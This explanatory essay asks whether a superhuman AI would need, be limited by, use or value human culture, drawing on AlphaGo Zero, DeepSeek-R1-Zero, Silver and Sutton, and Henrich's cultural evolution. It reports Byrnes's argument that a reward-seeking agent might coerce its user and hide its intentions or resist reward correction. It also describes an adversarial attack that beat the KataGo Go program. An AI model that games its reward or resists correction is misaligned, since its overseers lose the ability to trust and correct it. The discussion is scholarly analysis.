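# Would Advanced AI Study Human Culture and Evolution, or Outgrow Them?

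## The separate questions inside the debate

Researchers in artificial intelligence, philosophy and anthropology disagree about how useful human culture and evolutionary history would be to an AI far more capable than people. Here, *human context* means what people know, value and do, together with the cultural and evolutionary history that explains it. A *superhuman learner* is a system that learns, by any method, to outperform the best people across most fields. The debate over whether such a learner would study human context or outgrow it involves five separate questions, and people who seem to disagree have often answered different ones.

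Suppose a superhuman learner discovers a new battery electrolyte, and cells that use it store more energy and last longer. This raises five separate questions. Did the system have to learn from human culture to get that far (need)? Did learning from people cap or distort what it could discover (limit)? Would an internal model that could predict what people do help it reach its goals (use)? Would it value people or their history for their own sake (interest)? Would it have to explain its chemistry in human terms, and for whose benefit (bridge)?

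Real battery searches, though far short of superhuman, already provide concrete examples for these questions. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*, researchers from Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, cut a list of more than 32 million candidate materials to 23. They then made one of the 23, a solid electrolyte, and built a working prototype with it. Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery* reports that AI did the early filtering, a supercomputer ran slower physics-based calculations on the remaining candidates, and the team ruled out ingredients that were rare, toxic or expensive. Chemists already knew five of the final 23.

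### Need

A group under the engineer Chibueze Amanchukwu at the University of Chicago uses software to rank possible battery electrolyte molecules by a score that balances three properties. The data behind the score come from 250 research papers that go back to the earliest days of lithium-ion batteries. These are an example of *human data*, which means text, games, demonstrations or ratings that people produce and developers use in training. Whether a system could do without human data depends on how the system learns.

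Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from human data. Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple processing units with connections of adjustable strength. They *pretrain* it on an enormous quantity of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to make wrong predictions less likely. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some grasp of how arguments usually go, so the network learns these too. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for six models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the team credits this stage with most of a model's knowledge.

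Software wrote some of that text. The K2 Team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, including mathematical solutions and rewritten documents. But programs that write synthetic text have generally learned to write from human text, so much of this data still derives indirectly from people.

After pretraining comes *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is based on correctness, in areas such as mathematics and code where answers can be checked. The K2 Team lets its largest model act in a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated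 user. A verifier scores the outcome, and the update favours whatever succeeded. Nobody shows the model how to do the task at this stage, but people still decide which tasks to set and what counts as success.

In *self-play*, a system improves by playing or solving tasks against copies of itself, and it can do so without human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. Its network started with random settings, so at first it played at random. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the result. A search then plays out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, and the program uses the search results to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the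 score. Training moves the network's estimate toward the actual result and its move probabilities toward the search's choices, and the improved network plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program that relied on handcrafted human knowledge, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

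Board games are an easy case because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games at no risk, and every game can be scored automatically. For a battery, the nearest thing to a final score is a slow laboratory test, and no exact rules define what to try. Even in board games, AlphaZero's skill stayed narrow. DeepMind, the company that built it, trained a separate network for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that learned chess cannot play Go well.

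Some systems combine the two approaches. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model both invents tasks and solves them. In the coding version, an outside program checks each task and works out the correct answer, and the model earns reward for the quality of its tasks as well as for its solutions. People supply no examples during this stage, but they supplied many before it. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applied the method to two Qwen2.5-Coder models that had already been pretrained. So a system may need human data early in training but not later, and anyone who says AI "needs" human culture should specify the stage.

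### Limit

A system can need human data without suffering from it. It can also suffer from data it never needed.

What earlier chemists had chosen to study limited what the Chicago group's software could propose. The group wanted a generative model, ElectrolyteGPT, to propose new battery molecules, but most existing models of this type came out of drug research. Amanchukwu told the University of Chicago that with the data available in the literature, such a model produces drug-like molecules. The group had to assemble its own set of electrolyte compounds before the proposals looked like battery materials.

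That is a distortion, and the group corrected it. A cap would be more serious, because a system that started from human knowledge could then never make certain discoveries. ElectrolyteGPT is poor evidence for a cap. Jaemin Kim, a researcher on the project, says in UChicago News' *"ElectrolyteGPT" can generate new formulations for battery development* that generative AI can produce molecules nobody has synthesized. A new molecule of a familiar type is only modestly novel, though. The Microsoft team's prototype is also ambiguous evidence. The team chose a material from its 23 finalists that was related to ones researchers already knew how to make. Human habit may have led them to overlook something better, or they may have just wanted a prototype that worked.

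How far an AI can go beyond human ideas depends heavily on where its reward comes from. If human raters score each chemistry it proposes, it learns to produce what raters recognise as good, and an idea they can't understand gets no reward. If the score comes from a conductivity measurement, a bizarre idea that works will be rewarded. Two copies of one pretrained model, trained on the same human text, could therefore end up with quite different limits.

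### Use

Even if a system gets the chemistry right and has nothing more to learn from chemists, it may still do better if it understands people. At Chicago, people test the molecules that the software proposes, and beyond the laboratory there are manufacturers, regulators and buyers. The search criteria also depend on people. The Microsoft team discarded toxic and expensive ingredients, and those criteria depend on what living bodies tolerate and what human markets charge.

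An AI has an *instrumental* interest in people if understanding them helps it reach another goal. AlphaZero had no such interest, since it learned by playing itself and could beat Stockfish without knowing anything about chess players. A system that had to negotiate with people for lithium would have one. Even a language model, which needs human text for pretraining, may gain little from predicting how people behave if it is then used only to check proofs.

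### Interest

A *terminal* interest is an interest in something for its own sake. Understanding something, even in detail, doesn't require a terminal interest in it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes in detail without caring about the victim at all, and the battery system could likewise predict everyone it deals with without valuing any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill humanity, take this separation further in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could study the world and test hypotheses without anything like fascination, just as chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. If so, an AI's skill at discovery would not show that it is curious about anything, including humans.

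In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that a system's knowledge can affect its motives. He grants that a system can know what honesty means and have no motive to be honest. But pretraining on human writing plausibly gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to end up structuring its motives. Natural selection could not point human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had a concept of it. If Carlsmith is right, the five questions are still logically independent, but whether a system needs human culture can affect how likely it is to be interested in it.

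Even if an AI is truly interested in humanity, that interest may not extend to living people. The Chicago score is calculated from the 250 papers, and it would not change if the chemists who wrote them all retired. Information about humans, such as texts, genomes and brain scans, is easy to copy, and once an AI has it, the people it came from can add only new information. Those people need food, land and energy for as long as they live. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would keep humans alive for the sake of its history. If it did care about that history, they suggest, it might preserve human brains, or store a digital record of how our atoms were arranged and perhaps occasionally run a simulated person. They call this outcome horrible too.

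A living society keeps producing information that no archive contains, and nobody can recover human history once it is lost. These are reasons for hope, but they would protect living people only if the new information were worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources, such as simulating people or studying other AIs. Even then, an AI that keeps people as a source of data has no obvious reason to let them run their own lives.

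### Bridge

Amanchukwu's group judges an electrolyte by ionic conductivity (how easily charged atoms move through it), oxidative stability (how well it resists one kind of chemical breakdown) and Coulombic efficiency (how much of the charge that goes into the battery comes back out). These measures belong to a chemist's *ontology*, the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world. A superhuman learner need not share that ontology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a neural network learns its own features from data. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

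Machines may find some of the same things people did. AlphaZero learned chess without human games to copy, and it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings and played them frequently during training. The structure of chess seems to favour them. A *natural abstraction* is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because the world's structure favours it. These openings are weak evidence that machines share such concepts with us, since two players can make the same moves for different reasons. An *alien concept*, at the other extreme, is one that a machine uses but nobody can adequately express in human terms.

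If the battery system's reasoning rests on alien concepts, it can still provide a recipe that works, but it cannot make the reasoning *legible*, so that a competent person could follow and check it. A factory may not mind, but a safety regulator would want to know why the cell will not catch fire in its tenth year, and might refuse to approve the cell without an answer. In that case the system benefits from explaining itself whether or not it cares about anyone's safety. A system that dealt only with other machines might have no reason to explain anything, and even one that valued people deeply could be unable to explain its reasoning in terms they understand.

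### The main positions

Most participants care mainly about one or two of the five questions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience, with human knowledge as a starting point. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution supports the contrary view, that intelligence achieves little without cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations and that no individual could rediscover alone. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have argued that a curious AI would value humans because they are interesting. Others hold that any AI would have practical reasons to study people, whatever it values. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's interest in us would leave us alive and well.

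These positions depend on three disputed questions. The first is when an AI needs a model of people to succeed, which matters for the practical argument. The second is whether machine concepts match human ones, which affects both how far human knowledge could mislead a machine and how easily people could understand what it finds. The third is whether anyone can explain to people what machines know. Shared concepts would help but would not guarantee this, because a proof can use only familiar ideas and still be too long for anyone to follow.

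## The case that a superhuman learner would leave human knowledge behind

The argument that AI will outgrow human knowledge starts from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of the field and found the same pattern in area after area. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program. The program improves quickly, which pleases them. After some years progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program.

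The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants filled their programs with knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs written to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes.

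Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a typical research project is so short that the supply of computation looks fixed. Adding human knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program, so researchers add it. Over a longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it, such as search and learning, do better. Hand-built knowledge can even complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use the new computation. He concludes that researchers should build machines that can discover things, and should stop filling them with what people have already discovered.

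The Bitter Lesson is mostly about knowledge that programmers write in by hand. It is much less clear whether the lesson also covers knowledge that a system learns from human data. Modern speech recognisers learn from huge collections of recorded speech, and language models learn from human writing without programmers coding in rules of grammar. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* accordingly counts language models among the lesson's successes. On that reading, the lesson counts against having experts write rules, but not against using human culture as training material.

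In *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), published six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that every success so far had still required a great deal of human ingenuity. Convolution, the technique that lets an image network recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture, is a human idea about how images work. Sutton's essay concedes that vision networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. This barely weakens his argument, since assuming that objects can appear anywhere in a picture is far from having a theory of what cats look like. A bigger gap in his evidence is that all of his cases have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, so they provide little evidence about fields where people can't agree on what success would be.

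### Imitation, judgement and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton extend the argument to human data. They grant that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at a huge range of tasks, but they doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman at many important ones, because existing human data does not contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. They add that the best human data will soon run out and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures.

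This cap isn't strict, because imitation can give a model broader knowledge than any one person has and may occasionally produce something new. A model trained on the medical literature, for example, has more medical knowledge than any doctor and might connect two findings that no single person has read together. But a model that learns only by predicting text has no way to find out whether a new idea is true, because it gets no feedback from the world when the text is wrong.

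Silver gives the example of a language model trained in a society where everyone believed the Earth was flat. However capable it became, the model would go on believing this unless it could test the belief against the world. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* makes the same point with examples from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Without testing its ideas against the world, Silver and Sutton argue, an AI becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

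The flat-Earth example somewhat understates what a learner could get from text, because a society's writings record observations as well as beliefs. From reports of ships dropping below the horizon, or of the Earth's curved shadow on the Moon, a clever reader might infer that the Earth is round even if the writers never did. But the reader would still be limited to what those writers had observed.

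Human raters impose a second cap, even on a system that learns by trial and error, because they don't reward ideas they don't recognise as good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, since the raters judge an idea before anyone has seen its consequences, and they think it usually caps performance.

The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Human experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be a good move (Fortune, 2026). If professionals had been scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they would have trained it not to play that move.

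Experience is supposed to remove both caps. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a materials researcher from the measured strength of a sample. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's approval of the recipe isn't grounded, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

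Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that software can check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. Through reinforcement learning, it then generated 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, by interacting with the proof-checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

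But AlphaProof and AlphaGo both began with human data. AlphaGo learned to predict the moves in human games before it played against itself, and it still found move 37. Starting with human data evidently didn't prevent either system from going beyond what it learned from humans once the reward came from the game or the proof checker. This supports Silver and Sutton's claim about rewards, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that a system is better off without any human data.

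### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind tested that stronger claim in Go and reported the result in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). AlphaGo Zero was the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero and learned in the same way, starting from random play. Before each move in training, its search simulated 1,600 continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Earlier versions had relied on hand-designed features and a first stage of training on human games. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves, and whose turn it was.

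The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips while its opponent used 48 chips spread across several machines. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The team then compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning roughly three games in four.

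| Version | Learned first from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat leading professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Investors in Silver's new company credit self-play with a bigger effect than the experiment supports. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, write in their investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, that removing human pretraining and learning purely from self-play raised the system's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a simpler search than AlphaGo Lee.

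AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it shared Zero's network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Zero led Master by 327 points, less than a quarter of its lead over AlphaGo Lee, and won their match 89 games to 11. So most of the improvement came from better algorithms, but the program without human knowledge ended up clearly stronger.

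The team also compared imitation with self-play directly by training the same network design to predict moves from a large collection of human games. This human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, including common corner sequences, some of which it later dropped in favour of its own variations. It learned ladders only late in training, though human beginners learn these repeated chases in their first lessons. In Go, at least, the human curriculum wasn't necessary. Human players have since learned from the machines, and researchers have taught some of AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters.

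### Two companies betting on experience

Silver left Google DeepMind to try the same approach on everything else. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026, according to company filings examined by Fortune. He wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge.

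The company calls its planned system a superlearner. Huang and Lin say it would use no pretraining or imitation, and could rediscover and then surpass language, science, mathematics and technology. This goes further than Silver's paper with Sutton, in which they predict that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience and praise AlphaProof, a program that started from human proofs. The paper's prediction could come true even if the superlearner fails.

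Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it added six people it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play in the video game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. The money and the recruits show that investors and researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

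AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for a company that wants to avoid human data. StarCraft has far more possible actions at each moment than Go, and a winning plan may take thousands of actions to succeed. AlphaStar's developers first trained it to imitate replays of human games, then kept using human strategies to guide its exploration. In a test without the human data, the program was much weaker. The same researchers may have better methods now, but the world outside games is more like StarCraft than Go in these respects, and far messier than either.

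Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Today's language models mostly stop learning when training ends, and a network that does learn something new may lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can go on learning. He says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he has disagreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel over how much people learn by imitation. Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much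 power as a human brain uses.

The two founders may be heading in different directions. Sutton and Javed believe the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations have to keep changing, which they call the big world hypothesis. They also think synthetic data is "a big mistake". But Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", as Huang and Lin put it, and *Ineffable Intelligence*, from Lightspeed, another of its investors, refers to "engineering environments". If the big world hypothesis is right, a superlearner that learns in built worlds will eventually encounter things their builders left out.

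### Language models that learn without worked examples

The closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The model earned reward for reaching a correct answer, which software could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in a specified format.

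DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although the reward did not directly encourage this. Its reasoning was often hard for people to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a stage of training on readable examples before the reinforcement learning.

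The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and text on that scale contains many examples of people checking their work, noticing a mistake and starting again. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model when to use habits it had already learned from human text, and the experiment can't show whether it did this or invented new ones.

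*Absolute Zero*, the 2025 method in which one model invents its own tasks and solves them, also removed the human problem sets. Every task concerns a short computer program. The model must predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

The reward for inventing tasks pushes the model toward problems at the edge of its ability. If the solver succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns 1 − *p*, except that it earns nothing when *p* is 0. The proposer therefore earns nothing for problems the solver always or never solves, and earns most for those it rarely solves. The process began with a single program that returned its input. A seven-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although all of its practice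 was on code. This model, too, had been pretrained on human text and code.

Developers could not simply skip pretraining on human text. Two Go players making random moves will still finish a game, and one will win, so AlphaGo Zero got a usable signal from its first game. An untrained language model, by contrast, produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is one in 10^100, so a verifier that rewards only correct answers would almost certainly never give a reward. Pretraining makes correct answers likely enough for trial and error to begin. Training without human text needs another way to start, such as a series of environments that rewards very simple achievements first and harder ones later.

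Later systems, such as the K2 Team's 2026 models, also begin with pretraining. These results are good evidence that a system that has already learned from humans can improve without further human teaching in areas where software can check the answers. They don't show whether a system could gain general knowledge without learning from humans at all.

### The cost of experience

AlphaGo Zero could practise Go quickly, playing 4.9 million games in its first run at about 19 a second. Even a laboratory that ran 1,000 chemistry experiments a day would need more than 13 years to run that many, and few of those experiments would give a result as clear as a won game.

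Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They say that game-playing agents never moved from simulation, with its closed problems and precise rewards, to the open-ended problems of reality. In their view, this is why the field turned to human data, which offered examples of an enormous variety of tasks. They also admit that physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which could naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. Their answer is that agents will soon learn from long streams of real experience, operating computers, telescopes and robotic arms, and will build an internal model of the world to plan with. An agent with a good model needs fewer real experiments, because it can test most of its ideas in the model.

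Learning from a simulator would be quicker, but a simulator built by people depends on human knowledge. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent searching for stronger materials could take its reward from a materials simulator. The simulator can only contain physics that people understood well enough to program. An agent could use it to find materials that nobody had thought of, but not to discover that the physics was wrong, just as an agent in a simulator built by the flat-Earth society could not discover that the Earth is round.

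The objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers quickly and exactly without a laboratory. An AI might far surpass people in those fields while still depending on them in fields like biology, where finding answers can require growing cells for days. Whether skill in fields with fast checks would speed up learning in fields with slow ones is an open question, and Silver's programme depends heavily on the answer.

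### Blind spots in self-play

A system that learns only from itself meets only the situations it creates. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave investigated this limitation in KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mainly through self-play and plays at a superhuman level. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it.

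The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other top Go programs, and a human expert learned it and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

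KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but the weakness remained. In a 2024 follow-up, several of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated retraining against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same ring trick.

After millions of games of superhuman practice, KataGo still had a weakness that an attentive amateur could see. Strong average performance should therefore not be treated as complete understanding, and the weakness suggests that a learner with no human teachers might lack some simple idea that every human student has. But this is weaker evidence for the value of human data than it first appears, because the attacker found the weakness through its own trial and error. KataGo had lacked practice against a different kind of opponent,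 which a machine could provide.

This may matter little in a science such as chemistry, where no opponent searches for flaws in a theory and a blind spot could last for years without causing harm. It matters more when the system faces human competitors or criminals, who look for weaknesses to exploit. A system trained only against copies of itself would also have no practice dealing with people, whether in traffic or in a negotiation game such as Diplomacy.

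### Who chooses the reward?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement-learning agents pursue the goals people intend, accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast that such agents could become superhuman. But he objects that Silver and Sutton have no workable answer to what the agents should be rewarded for.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. If someone asked for help with fitness, a neural network would combine their heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a score. It would then adjust the weight of each signal according to how satisfied the user was. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone starts gaming them, and they acknowledge that the approach comes with no guarantee.

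Byrnes thinks the design fails because a sufficiently capable agent that maximised step counts and heart-rate scores could do best by forcing its user to exercise. If every available combination of signals has a dangerous optimum like this, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. Correcting the reward whenever the agent misbehaves works for now, and he expects it to keep producing impressive results for some time. It stops working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because an agent that wants its current reward has a motive to hide its intentions or prevent the change.

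He also thinks that leaving human data behind would remove a safeguard that today's systems get almost by accident. A language model that learns to predict how a kind person writes will tend to write like one, but an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions does not pick up this tendency, however well it understands people. Carlsmith hopes that early exposure to human writing would shape an AI's motives around concepts such as honesty, but this would not apply to a superlearner that had never read any.

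Silver and Sutton reply that an agent which keeps learning could notice when its behaviour distresses people and change course. That helps only if the agent's reward makes the distress count, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to specify such a reward. His objection does not challenge their forecast about capability, but it gives companies a reason not to build the system. If he is right, a superhuman learner might well outgrow human knowledge and be dangerous as a result.

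The agents Silver and Sutton propose would also be far from independent. Users would set the goals, report results such as whether a cake tasted good, and adjust the reward by saying how satisfied they are. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. They expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. Such an agent could discover chemistry that no chemist understands and still depend on people every day to tell it which chemistry is worth doing.

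### The result that would confirm the view

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but only to play Go. Language models have broad knowledge, most of it learned from people. To confirm the strong view, somebody would have to train a system from a random start, with no human text, demonstrations or ratings, and show that it had developed broad scientific ability.

The training environment would need as much scrutiny as the training data. A system that derived the laws of motion inside a simulator programmed with those laws would have recovered something people put there, much as AlphaGo Zero recovered human corner sequences from the rules of Go. That would still be an achievement, because it would show that a machine can find physics without reading about it. Stronger evidence would come from a system that used real instruments to find regularities its designers had not built in, and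 did so in several unrelated fields. It would also have to do this in a reasonable time, since a method that needs a century of laboratory work will lose to one that starts by reading the textbooks.

Examiners could not test such a system with an ordinary exam, because it might know a great deal of chemistry but have no word for an acid. They would have to ask it, for example, to predict which of two untested compounds conducts better, or to make a battery cell that outlasts the best one people have made.

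## The case that intelligence depends on inherited culture

No human could show that scientific discovery is possible without inherited culture, because everyone who has made a discovery grew up among people who already had language, tools and some knowledge of how the world works. Henrich (2016) argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that this dependence is what sets our species apart. People can live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic because of cumulative culture, and he thinks individual brainpower explains much less of their success than most people assume. If he is right, an AI that starts without human culture would lack the main thing that makes humans clever.

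### What lost explorers could not work out

Henrich collects stories of European explorers who starved in places where local people ate well. One is about Robert Burke and William Wills, who led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861. On the way back, they and their companion John King got stuck at Cooper's Creek, where they could not fish or hunt well enough to live. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases yield a kind of flour. The explorers then found nardoo and made their own cakes, which filled their stomachs, but they kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died in mid-1861. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him until a rescue party came.

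Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Henrich describes three ways the Yandruwandha reduced this danger. They rinsed the flour with a lot of water, which washes out much of the enzyme. They baked the cakes in direct contact with ash, which may break down more of it. They also ate nardoo porridge with mussel shells, which may keep the enzyme away from plant material it needs for its reaction.

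Trial and error is a poor way to discover any of this because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. A badly made cake still satisfies hunger. The damage builds up over weeks and feels like ordinary starvation, so a cook who changed one step at a time would not learn which step mattered. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got a clear result at the end of every game.

People who follow a useful practice often can't explain why it works. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents pellagra, a serious disease. Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) reports that people who followed the recipe told interviewers the ash was just their custom and wasn't necessary. "Culture is smarter than we are," Clarke and Heyes write in their review of the book. Henrich describes cumulative culture as a process in which each generation learns selectively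 from the one before, recombines and filters what it has learned, and passes on a larger and more useful body of knowledge. Much of this happens without anyone being aware of it.

Maxime Derex and colleagues reproduced the process in a 2019 experiment. Volunteers moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each one passed their last two arrangements to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the volunteers' understanding of why did not improve. Chains that could also pass on a written theory did not produce faster wheels than chains that couldn't. Most of the theories were too simple, and they narrowed what the next person tried. Inherited culture gave the volunteers a good design but also restricted their search for a better one, and Silver and Sutton fear human data will restrict AI in the same way. The physicist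 David Deutsch, who considers people universal explainers, gives individual understanding much more credit than Henrich does.

Henrich had already worked out, in a mathematical model from 2004, when a group's skills should grow and when they should decay. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of *N*. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary by a spread β, because some learners make lucky mistakes. In each generation,

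change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

In a big enough population, the luckiest learner surpasses the person they copied, and everyone in the next generation copies that learner. In a small population, the skill slowly disappears. The break-even population is about 80 people if α is five times β, and about 600 if it is seven times β. Archaeologists dispute how well this model fits the archaeological record. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in technology.

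The explorers were hungry and had only weeks to learn what local people had worked out over centuries, and their experience and ability did not help them much. Henrich also describes 27 experienced American frontiersmen who got lost in the rainforest of Panama in 1854. After their fishhook broke, they could not make a replacement that worked, and six of them died. He thinks small-brained monkeys from another forest would have outlived them. These stories are good evidence that general intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge, but much weaker evidence about what a mind could discover with more time, more attempts and better instruments, all of which an AI might have.

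### Toddlers and apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared people with other apes more directly in a 2007 study in *Science*. They gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or using a pointing gesture to find a reward.

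On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to learn the rest of what their group knows.

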